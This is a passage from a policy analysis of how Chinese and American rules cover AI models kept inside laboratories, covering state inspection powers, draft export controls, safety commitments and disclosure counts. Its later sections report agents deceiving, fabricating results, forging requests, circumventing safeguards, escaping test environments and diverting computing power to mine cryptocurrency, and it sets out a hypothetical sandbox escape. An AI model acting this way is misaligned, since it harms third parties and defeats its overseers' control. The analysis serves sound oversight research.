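The ride-hailing company Didi is a better comparison for inspection. The CAC opened a security investigation within days of Didi's US listing in 2021, and two weeks later seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, sent teams into its offices. Officials could inspect Moonshot in the same way at any time. They could copy its models, question its engineers and order it to stop a training run, and neither Article 2 of the Interim Measures nor the lack of a penalty in Framework 3.0 would protect it.

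On this view, anything a Chinese developer does can trigger intervention, and officials can see whatever they demand, stop whatever they like, and impose penalties that no statute limits. A company that knows this may be cautious without being told to be. Investors seem to take the threat seriously. After news of the DeepSeek and Moonshot investigation, Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 7.4% and MiniMax's by 6.3%, and a portfolio manager told Bloomberg that unclear regulation might slow Chinese model development, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*.

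But the Ant case shows less about oversight of in-house work than people often assume. A share sale needs official approval and a published prospectus, so regulators knew what Ant was planning and when. Ma had also drawn attention with a speech. An unreleased model requires neither approval nor a prospectus. The case shows that Chinese officials can stop almost anything they have noticed and decided to stop, but it does not show how they would notice a laboratory's agents escaping from a test.

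### Why access may not be oversight

Officials have mostly used their access for purposes other than checking safety. The state's golden shares were in media businesses, and the 2026 summonses concerned leaked data. That summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to unreleased models, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. Regulators might still find a safety problem by chance in the process.

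The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) might fail to recognise a model that has learned to behave well when it detects an evaluation. Such models are difficult to catch even for specialists with full access, and the CAC built its expertise on political content. Wang Zhiwei, who works for the CAC, has acknowledged gaps in China's testing. Officials could borrow experts from universities or state laboratories, as they do for ethics reviews, but those experts often work with the companies they would be judging.

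Chinese officials also have no reliable supply of information from companies. No rule clearly requires a developer to report what its agents did in a test, unless the test caused a reportable network security incident. California receives summaries without asking, whereas China relies on officials to ask. Companies that expect a severe and unpredictable response also have a reason to withhold embarrassing results, so the power the state showed in the Ant case may reduce what officials learn.

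China's leaders also want AI to develop quickly. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi compared AI to the steam engine and told officials that China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making major technological revolution". The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese policy follows a cycle in which leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The crackdown on Ant and Didi came when many in the Party believed China had largely caught up in AI, and when the economy was growing quickly enough to absorb the damage. After ChatGPT's release, the planners at the NDRC gained influence, and new regulations had to be assessed for their effect on the economy and business sentiment.

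If Carnegie is right, informal control is weakest when Chinese developers are trailing American ones. The Ant case would then be weak evidence that Beijing would restrain a laboratory during a close race, since officials used those powers when they thought restraint would do little harm. The cycle Carnegie describes is less useful for predicting what happens next because, by its account, China now combines confidence in its AI with a weak economy, which the leadership had not faced since AI policy became a priority in 2017.

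### The minister's monitoring platform

Some of the best evidence about what officials can see comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry has the widest powers to look. In September 2026 he published an article on AI risks in the CAC's magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for an AI security supervision platform to strengthen monitoring and early warning. He also wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

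The minister's requests may indicate that the state has limited information about companies' frontier work. He would have less need to ask for a platform if he already received regular information about frontier models, and his request for laws on research suggests that he considers current laws inadequate in that area. Limited information would also fit how the CAC appears to have learned of the distillation campaigns.

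The article supports other readings at least as well. A Chinese summary by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (2026), on a page that carries a notice about AI-generated content, gives the wording as *jianli wanshan*, "establish and improve", a stock phrase that could describe something that partly exists. It gives the platform's purpose as tracking trends in potential risks, closing loopholes in time and regularly publishing prevention guides. That sounds more like a centre for collecting reports of deepfakes and new hacking tools than a means of monitoring work inside laboratories. Chen might also have been trying to secure a role for his ministry in AI policy, where the CAC and the NDRC already compete. The call for coordination could also mean that several agencies each hold some information and don't share it.

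Chen's list of six risks favours the reading about external threats: political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. In the cyberattack section he cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He did not list the risk of a developer losing control of its model, although TC260's Framework 3.0 warned about it a day after his article appeared online. Bloomberg's report, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), concluded that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. Even Chen put innovation first, calling it "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

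The article is modest evidence that the state lacks a systematic view of AI risks. It provides little evidence about whether officers could examine a particular laboratory if they chose to, and laws already in force would let them do so.

### No public case on safety grounds

There appears to be no public record of Chinese officials stopping or inspecting a company's in-house frontier work because they feared what the model might do. The closest known cases are the DeepSeek and Moonshot visits, which concerned data. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that no such intervention has happened. The CAC didn't announce the DeepSeek and Moonshot visits, which became known because people with knowledge of them spoke to an American publication, and a private conversation about a dangerous test could easily have gone unreported. But Chinese regulators usually publicise enforcement when they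 want to warn other companies, as they did with Ant and Didi, so they would probably have announced a safety inspection meant to deter other laboratories.

The second premise of the race objection is wrong if it claims that Chinese developers operate free of the state. Chinese authorities could halt their research overnight, which no official in California or New York can do. But Chinese developers don't seem to face a regular check on unreleased models that would slow them down as a compulsory test would. They risk official action mostly over leaked data, politically awkward output or a public scandal, and a careful company could use a risky model in-house for months without causing any of these.

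## Chinese controls on moving advanced models abroad

One Chinese duty can apply to a model before its developer releases it, but only if the model, or control over it, moves abroad. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue that limits what companies may export. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

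The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, often to protect industries in which China leads. They added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. The July 2025 version, which CSET translated in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery manufacturing.

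### A draft list and a duty that already applies

Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft would prohibit exports of six AI technologies and restrict exports of 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibited group includes software that generates and mutates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure or core government systems, and high-performance agents for use in such settings. The restricted group includes tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some AI chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

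Frontier models are mostly in the restricted group. The draft would require a licence for a large model's "core technology", which means its weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running it faster.

The licensing rules were still a proposal in October, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The stated purpose of registration is to inform the ministry about export demand and guard against risks, so it is not the same as a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for the duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that the ministry is gathering data to help it decide what to license.

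Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which appeared on a legal website on 20 November, still calls the additions proposals. But it also describes the comments as "due", so Akin probably wrote it before the deadline. It is uncertain whether the ministries have since adopted the list.

### Which models would need a licence

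The draft has three tests for a covered model. The table shows which Chinese models met them in October and whether a model that its developer keeps in-house could meet them. The October results use ChinaTalk's figures from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Test | Chinese models that met it | Could an unreleased model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None, by Epoch AI's estimates | Yes, after a large enough training run |
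| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Yes, from the design stage |
| Global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on the ranking | Hardly, because the rankings are public |

Accounts of the draft differ on how these tests combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, applies the 2 trillion figure only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. On that reading, Kimi K3 would be exempt if Moonshot had used no such data. ChinaTalk, Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal read each test as sufficient on its own and treat important data as a separate entry.

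The lawyers' reading is better supported. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes an exclusion for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data, if they also meet conditions on security and on what they reproduce. The firm adds that this exclusion applies only to the entry on data. A model could therefore qualify for it and still need a licence because of its size.

The parameter count matters most for now, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the computing threshold. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. Many Chinese developers save chips by building models that activate only a small part of their network for each task. These models need less computing power to train, so a test based on computing power alone would miss some of the most capable Chinese systems. But ChinaTalk notes that developers could design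 models to stay just under 2 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough. This may explain why DeepSeek registered in October although, by ChinaTalk's account, none of its models had 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek may instead have registered under another entry or out of caution. Unreleased models would rarely appear in public rankings, so this test would probably miss a laboratory's best in-house system until its release.

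### Access from abroad and open-weight releases

According to China's commerce ministry, selling foreigners access to a model that runs in China doesn't count as exporting it. A ministry spokesperson told reporters that licensing depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, while customers who send questions through a programming interface, an app or a website receive only the answers. Lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device are also outside the controls.

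The same reasoning should apply to a company's own staff. If engineers in a Singapore office use an unreleased model that runs on servers in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China and the company probably has no obligation to the ministry. This reasoning would not cover sending the weights to the Singapore office. It also would not cover hosting the model on an American cloud service, as Z.ai has done with some of its products, because the technology would then be on another company's servers abroad.

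An open-weight release makes a model's weights available worldwide at once, but the draft treats it leniently. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. New releases would qualify for automatic licensing, which lets exports proceed once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The first companies to register seem to have had little trouble. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a social media account run by the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the registration requirement began. The account had reason to make the process look easy, but it gives a specific outcome and date.

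Even a light procedure gives the state notice of releases that the filing rules may miss. A developer that only posts weights on a foreign website might never file with the CAC, but it would now have to tell the commerce ministry first. That notice could come only shortly before publication, when the developer's own researchers might already have been using the model for months.

The draft is milder than ideas officials discussed over the summer. In July the commerce ministry was considering limiting foreign users' ability to download Chinese model weights, according to United Daily News' *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制*, which cites the Financial Times. Some companies had told officials that the stricter proposals could slow Chinese AI development and weaken the country in the technology race, the same objection raised against US rules. It is unknown whether this changed the draft, but the ministry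 says it listened to the main companies before publishing.

### A model on rented foreign servers

The rules come closest to covering in-house work when a Chinese developer uses computers abroad. Suppose a laboratory trains a 5-trillion-parameter model in China only for its own research. The size is realistic, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The laboratory then copies the weights to rented servers in Malaysia, where it has enough chips to run thousands of research agents. It still owns and controls the model.

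Once the catalogue takes effect, the laboratory would probably need a licence. The ministry treats deployment of a restricted model abroad as an export, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company can't assume it is exempt just because it still runs the model itself. Automatic licensing is available where the risk is "relatively controllable". The ministry gives the example of a company's own overseas cloud, and separately mentions computing centres that Chinese companies build and run. The owner of rented servers might be able to copy the weights, so the laboratory could need an ordinary licence, which officials might refuse or delay.

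The rules are less clear if the laboratory trains the model in Malaysia from the start. The finished weights would not be exported from China, but the architecture and training code would be. Both count as core technology, and the parameter count is fixed before training begins, so the laboratory might need permission before it trains the model. It could argue that plans for an untrained model are not yet the technology of a model that meets the threshold. The published explanations don't resolve this.

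The interim registration duty is narrower, applying when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a domestic technology for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other circumstances. On a plain reading, a laboratory that rents servers in its own name does none of these things, but it might if a foreign subsidiary ran the model under licence. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. Companies must decide for themselves whether the duty applies, and a cautious one might well register.

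If the draft becomes law in this form, a Chinese official could delay a laboratory's use of its own unreleased model through an ordinary licensing procedure. None of the American state laws seems to give officials that power. But the delay would affect only work that depends on foreign computers, since a laboratory with enough chips in China could run the same agents on the same model without a licence. The burden on developers would therefore depend on where they find computing power, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

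### What registration tells the state

According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must use the form to identify itself and the recipient, and to state the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected value. ChinaTalk reports that the company must also give the technology's code in the list and its secrecy grade.

A truthful entry for the Malaysian case would reveal that a particular laboratory had a very large unreleased model, and where and why it would run. New York's disclosure statement contains nothing about a company's models. But neither account of the Chinese form mentions test results, safeguards or past incidents, so a laboratory whose agents had broken out of a test environment the week before could complete it without reporting the escape. The commerce ministry doesn't handle AI safety assessments, and it is unclear whether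 it would pass an entry on to the CAC.

Officials have no obvious way to check for missing entries, because a company can send model weights over an encrypted connection without the customs check that a shipment of batteries goes through. The ministry would therefore depend on companies to report transfers honestly, or on another agency to notice them.

### Foreign buyers and departing staff

A foreign takeover can bring an unreleased model under the registration duty even if the model never moves, because the duty covers changes in who owns or controls a technology inside China. ChinaTalk says this effectively codifies the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for $2 billion. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the NDRC then led a security review, and the authorities had the deal reversed.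 Under the draft, officials could block a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had already moved its headquarters abroad.

The duty's effect on smaller investments is less certain, and the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority stakes among the open questions. Officials have also considered measures beyond the catalogue, according to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which relays a Reuters report from July. These include restricting certain sources of funding for AI start-ups and treating the leak or theft of core AI technology as a national security offence, possibly a crime. Such an offence would cover an engineer who copied model weights inside a laboratory, but not a company that used an unsafe model there.

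Staff who go abroad can also take technology with them, such as an engineer's knowledge of training methods. None of the three specific registration triggers covers travel or recruitment, although the ministry has the power to add others.

### Why the ministry's safety reasons don't amount to oversight

The ministry says its safety aims are preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control", according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Elsewhere it explains that non-state attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable ground for an export ban, but a Chinese company can still develop the same technology at home, and the catalogue doesn't require anyone to test whether the company can control it.

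ChinaTalk argues that the controls on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The list of core technologies supports this view, since a method for training models more cheaply is valuable to a competitor but not especially dangerous. In Chinese policy, this purpose overlaps with protecting national security. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

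American officials have also restricted who can use a model on national security grounds. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but it later lifted the restriction. The restriction went further than the Chinese draft in one respect, because the draft would still allow use through an interface. Such an order could also disrupt in-house research if it covered a developer's own foreign employees.

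On the four questions, the Chinese controls do well on the power to stop work and poorly on the rest. A transfer abroad or a change of control triggers them, so months of in-house use in Beijing would not. Officials see a form describing the transaction. Once the list is in force, they could refuse a licence, but the model would still be running in China. The consequences of a breach are the least clear, as neither etnet nor Jincheng Tongda & Neal mentions a penalty for failing to register. Even so, a company has a reason to comply if it plans to send something abroad and expects to need the ministry's permission for its next release.

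## What Chinese developers promise and publish about safety

AI developers can promise more than the law requires, such as testing a model before their own staff use it, naming the capabilities they consider too dangerous, and stopping work if a model reaches them. If Chinese developers have made such promises and keep them, American companies would not be alone in slowing down for safety. If only American developers have made them, American companies chose part of their burden and could drop it.

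### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains what the company will do as a model approaches them. Signatories also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, so the commitments cover models that never leave the company.

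Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit. Singer (2025) says in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others, but doesn't think their refusals necessarily showed a lack of interest.

Z.ai later told investors in its listing prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the commitments. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, in Julia Chen's newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), cites an accountability tracker that found Z.ai had provided no evidence of compliance in any of the commitments' five main areas by the February 2025 deadline. Z.ai had promised to stop at a threshold but had not disclosed what that threshold was.

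### The Alliance's commitments

In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic document. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium under the guidance of the industry ministry, organised the signing, and the ministry's think tank CAICT announced it. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. Singer found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text and thinks the drafters probably drew on it directly.

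The Chinese document is more demanding than the Seoul commitments on protecting data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it leaves out red lines, the main element of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

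The document does not restrict which models a company's own researchers may use, and for in-house use this omission matters more than anything it contains. A company could run red-team exercises, publish a page on its model's limitations and appoint a security committee while leaving its researchers' use of models unrestricted. By May 2026 more than 20 companies had signed, and one of their pledges was to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research". According to Inferential Gap, they had not publicly explained how they were meeting the commitments.

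The Alliance's pledges have sometimes turned into law. Singer traces China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the recommendations and industry self-discipline pledge that the Alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020. The 2024 commitments could also become law, especially now that the NDRC is preparing life-cycle legislation. However, the earlier work led to rules on products that the public used, and the 2024 commitments contain no threshold for legislators to copy.

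### A Chinese framework with red lines

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote a framework that includes red lines. It analyses each risk by the environment in which a model works, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes harm possible. For an in-house research agent, the environment might be a computing cluster that holds the company's source code, and the source of the threat might be the agent itself, pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The capability would be skill at running experiments without supervision.

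The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models against the framework in seven areas, including strategic deception, self-replication and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", the danger that Stix and colleagues associate most closely with in-house use. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the framework calls for suspending its development, its deployment or both. No tested model crossed any red line or the yellow line for autonomous AI research.

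Those results are more than a year old. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported in an *AI Safety in China* headline that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on its risk monitoring platform, though that threshold may not be one of the framework's red lines.

On paper, the framework is about as demanding as American developers' policies, and it shows that Chinese researchers take dangers inside laboratories seriously. But neither of the organizations that wrote it is one of China's leading commercial developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can't make Alibaba suspend a training run, and developers haven't promised to follow the framework.

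### What individual developers have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American evaluation group, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, none of them Chinese. The same month, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers and found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

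Both findings are nearly a year old, and a company could have published a framework since. The evidence from 2026 is patchier. In May, Inferential Gap reviewed the latest technical reports, blog posts and model cards from eight leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, and found no safety evaluation results in any of them. These documents accompany releases, so a company would not normally use them to publish a rule about in-house use. Still, a developer that reports no safety results for its released models is unlikely to have told the public much about its unreleased ones.

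Z.ai has since done the most. On 11 July its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in an internal letter that the company planned to spend around 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) on interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. He wrote, "The more powerful the capabilities, the more robust the safety constraints must be." On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.3, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, in stages. Subscribers to its coding products got the model first, selected security partners were to test it next, and the weights would be released after the tests. Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns.

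*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks under the plan, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Inferential Gap would have preferred no fixed release date, so that the tests could take as long as they needed. As the newsletter describes it, the plan controls who outside the company gets the model and when, but sets no capability level at which Z.ai would restrict its own engineers or stop training.

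DeepSeek has published less about its plans but has described at least one in-house problem. In September it said that agents in its production training system had looked for answers through channels they weren't supposed to use, tried to forge user requests, and tried to get around safeguards. DeepSeek tightened its access controls in response. This disclosure is more useful than a general pledge for understanding unreleased systems, and no Chinese rule clearly required it. DeepSeek didn't say what it would do if the agents succeeded next time.

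The others have mostly offered assurances. Alibaba and Moonshot say they test their systems regularly and update their safeguards. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after offering the model on its own services, but Inferential Gap considers the delay a technical matter rather than a safety measure. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI. Tencent and MiniMax had added little beyond the release documents in the May review. A safety department may well have the authority to keep an unready model from a company's researchers, but outsiders can't know unless the company tells them.

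*Inferential Gap* gives several reasons for the difference from leading American laboratories. Chinese developers have less computing power to spare and are trying to catch up. Unlike American laboratories, they face little pressure from employees, donors and campaigners who care about extreme risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. A company with that attitude would give its test results to the regulator and see little reason to publish them.

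### Counting safety results

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published the largest count of Chinese safety disclosures so far. It examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 of them, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine of the 31 had such a result at or before launch. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The report doesn't explain how the firm classified the remaining 13.

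SemiAnalysis counted a result as disclosure only if it concerned a named model and came from a test of something like harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It ignored general statements that a company had trained a model safely or evaluated it. DeepSeek's public description of its training methods, for instance, mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk management, but contains no score tied to a specific release.

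The 3.6% figure makes Chinese developers look worse than it should. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 releases include 116 research models and 741 meant for products. SemiAnalysis did not credit a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tested the largest would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

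SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many small models a company releases, and because these risks would matter most inside a laboratory.

A developer that publishes no safety tests may still have run them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. Companies have to test a model before they file it, and they send the results to the authorities but rarely publish them. CAICT also runs safety tests with companies from the Alliance. Its 2026 programme includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies may also be doing more of their own testing. El Balad's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينيون يتعلمون الخداع والتحايل على القيود*,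 an Arabic summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun to set up internal safety evaluation teams.

The count has no American equivalent, which limits its bearing on the race objection. Reuters notes only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches. Nobody has applied the same method to every small or experimental model from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia since 2021, and their share might also be very low. There is a gap between the best American reports and the best Chinese ones, but its size is unknown, and neither country's reports would normally cover a model that stayed in-house.

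### How Chinese agents behave in tests

Tests by outsiders give some idea of what Chinese developers may be seeing in private. At the end of September, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. The Straits Times published the report as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one experiment, agents competed for a simulated business contract. Those using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and they deceived more after learning from earlier rounds. In another, agents faced with broken tools or missing files invented results instead of admitting failure. American models did much the same in both experiments.

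An incident during the development of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, comes closer to in-house use. Researchers building ROME reported that it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems stopped it, and there was no evidence that the agent established itself on the other machine.

Most of the other cases were experiments that researchers designed to provoke failures, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, described the behaviour as the same warning signs that American laboratories see, "in less capable systems". He did not think it particularly dangerous at current levels. Singer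 told Reuters that incidents in China might go unreported.

The tests weaken one version of the race objection, in which American companies need in-house rules because of problems Chinese companies don't have. Chinese developers appear to have the same problems at an earlier stage. As their models improve, they will have more reason to restrict in-house use, whatever the law requires.

### What American developers promise about in-house use

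Nine of the twelve companies on METR's list are American, and several of their policies address in-house use directly. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the developer has reduced a system's risks to an acceptable level. DeepMind had previously required one only before an external launch.

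The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group reviews a safeguards report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. The rule for "Critical" models became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level for cyber capability. The company had already told Axios, after the Hugging Face attack, that it would rewrite its safety rules.

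Anthropic moved the other way. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and relies on published roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company best known for safety thus wrote a form of the race objection into its policy. Anthropic still paused some work later in the year, as did OpenAI, but by choice and not because a threshold required it.

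Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve of these policies against 65 criteria and found that the companies generally failed to specify the capability at which they would pause development. Companies also assess their own compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on their own survey answers. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

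*Nathan Goes to China*, a report by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on a visit to Chinese laboratories, concedes that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones, but argues that most of the difference disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. So an American rule that required every developer to match the strictest existing policies would probably change more at xAI than at Anthropic.

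### Which promises anyone can enforce

State law now gives American promises some legal force. California can fine a company for breaking its own published plan, and Illinois will add yearly audits. The Seoul commitments on their own never had such backing. However, companies may rewrite their plans, so California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing a pledge to pause.

No Chinese law gives the Alliance's commitments similar force. The industry ministry backs them, which Singer thinks gives them weight, and a signatory that caused a scandal could expect officials to remind it of what it had signed. That pressure would mostly come after the harm. The commitments also help officials less than a published plan would, because they are too general to show that a particular act in a laboratory is a breach.

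Foreign law could make Chinese promises more specific. California's law doesn't do so yet, since no Chinese training run is known to have reached its computing threshold. Inferential Gap considered the EU AI Act the most likely source of pressure. It expected several Chinese companies to rush to comply before enforcement began in August 2026, though it wasn't clear which of their models qualified or how much they valued the European market. A Chinese developer that complied would have to write risk assessments for European officials, even if the Chinese government didn't ask for them.

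The promises on the two sides also affect each other. Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on its lead, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A powerful Chinese open-weight release could meet that condition, and American developers could then relax their safeguards without breaking any promise.

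## One in-house incident under each system

Suppose a frontier developer finishes training a model in January 2027 and keeps it in-house. For six months its engineers use it to write code and run experiments. In July they test how well it can hack, and its agents get out of the test environment, enter another company's computers and copy some files. Nobody gets hurt, and the incident causes a few million dollars in damage. The scenario resembles OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, but is set a year later so that New York's law is in force. Assume that the developer is large enough for the local rules to apply in each place, and that in Europe it has signed the code of practice.

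### Six months without an incident

By July a Californian developer would have published its safety plan and sent the state's Office of Emergency Services two summaries of its risk assessments, unless it had chosen a slower schedule. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which the public can also submit. New York officials would have received similar summaries and a statement of who owns the company. The developer would not have had to mention in any of these documents that a hacking test was coming or how secure the test environment was.

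In Europe, whether the developer had to report on the model depends on the dispute over Recital 97 of the AI Act. If using the model inside the EU counts as placing it on the market, the developer had to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a full report on it in January. If the exception for internal processes applies, the report was never due.

A laboratory in Hangzhou would have had no obligations to the CAC, because the Interim Measures exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public. The laboratory's own ethics committee might have approved the project. The commerce ministry would have received a form only if the technology, or control over it, had moved abroad.

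### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53. Three require serious harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and a catastrophic risk that comes true, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The invented case falls far short of all three.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't require harm. Agents that falsified the records of what they had done probably deceived someone, but agents that only found and used a software flaw may not have.

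KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster, treats the evaluation clause as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the clause excludes only evaluations meant to bring out deception of the developer, and a hacking test has a different purpose. A developer could therefore have to report deception that happened during a hacking test. The condition about increased catastrophic risk is harder to satisfy, and the company first judges whether it is met. Its lawyers could plausibly decide either way.

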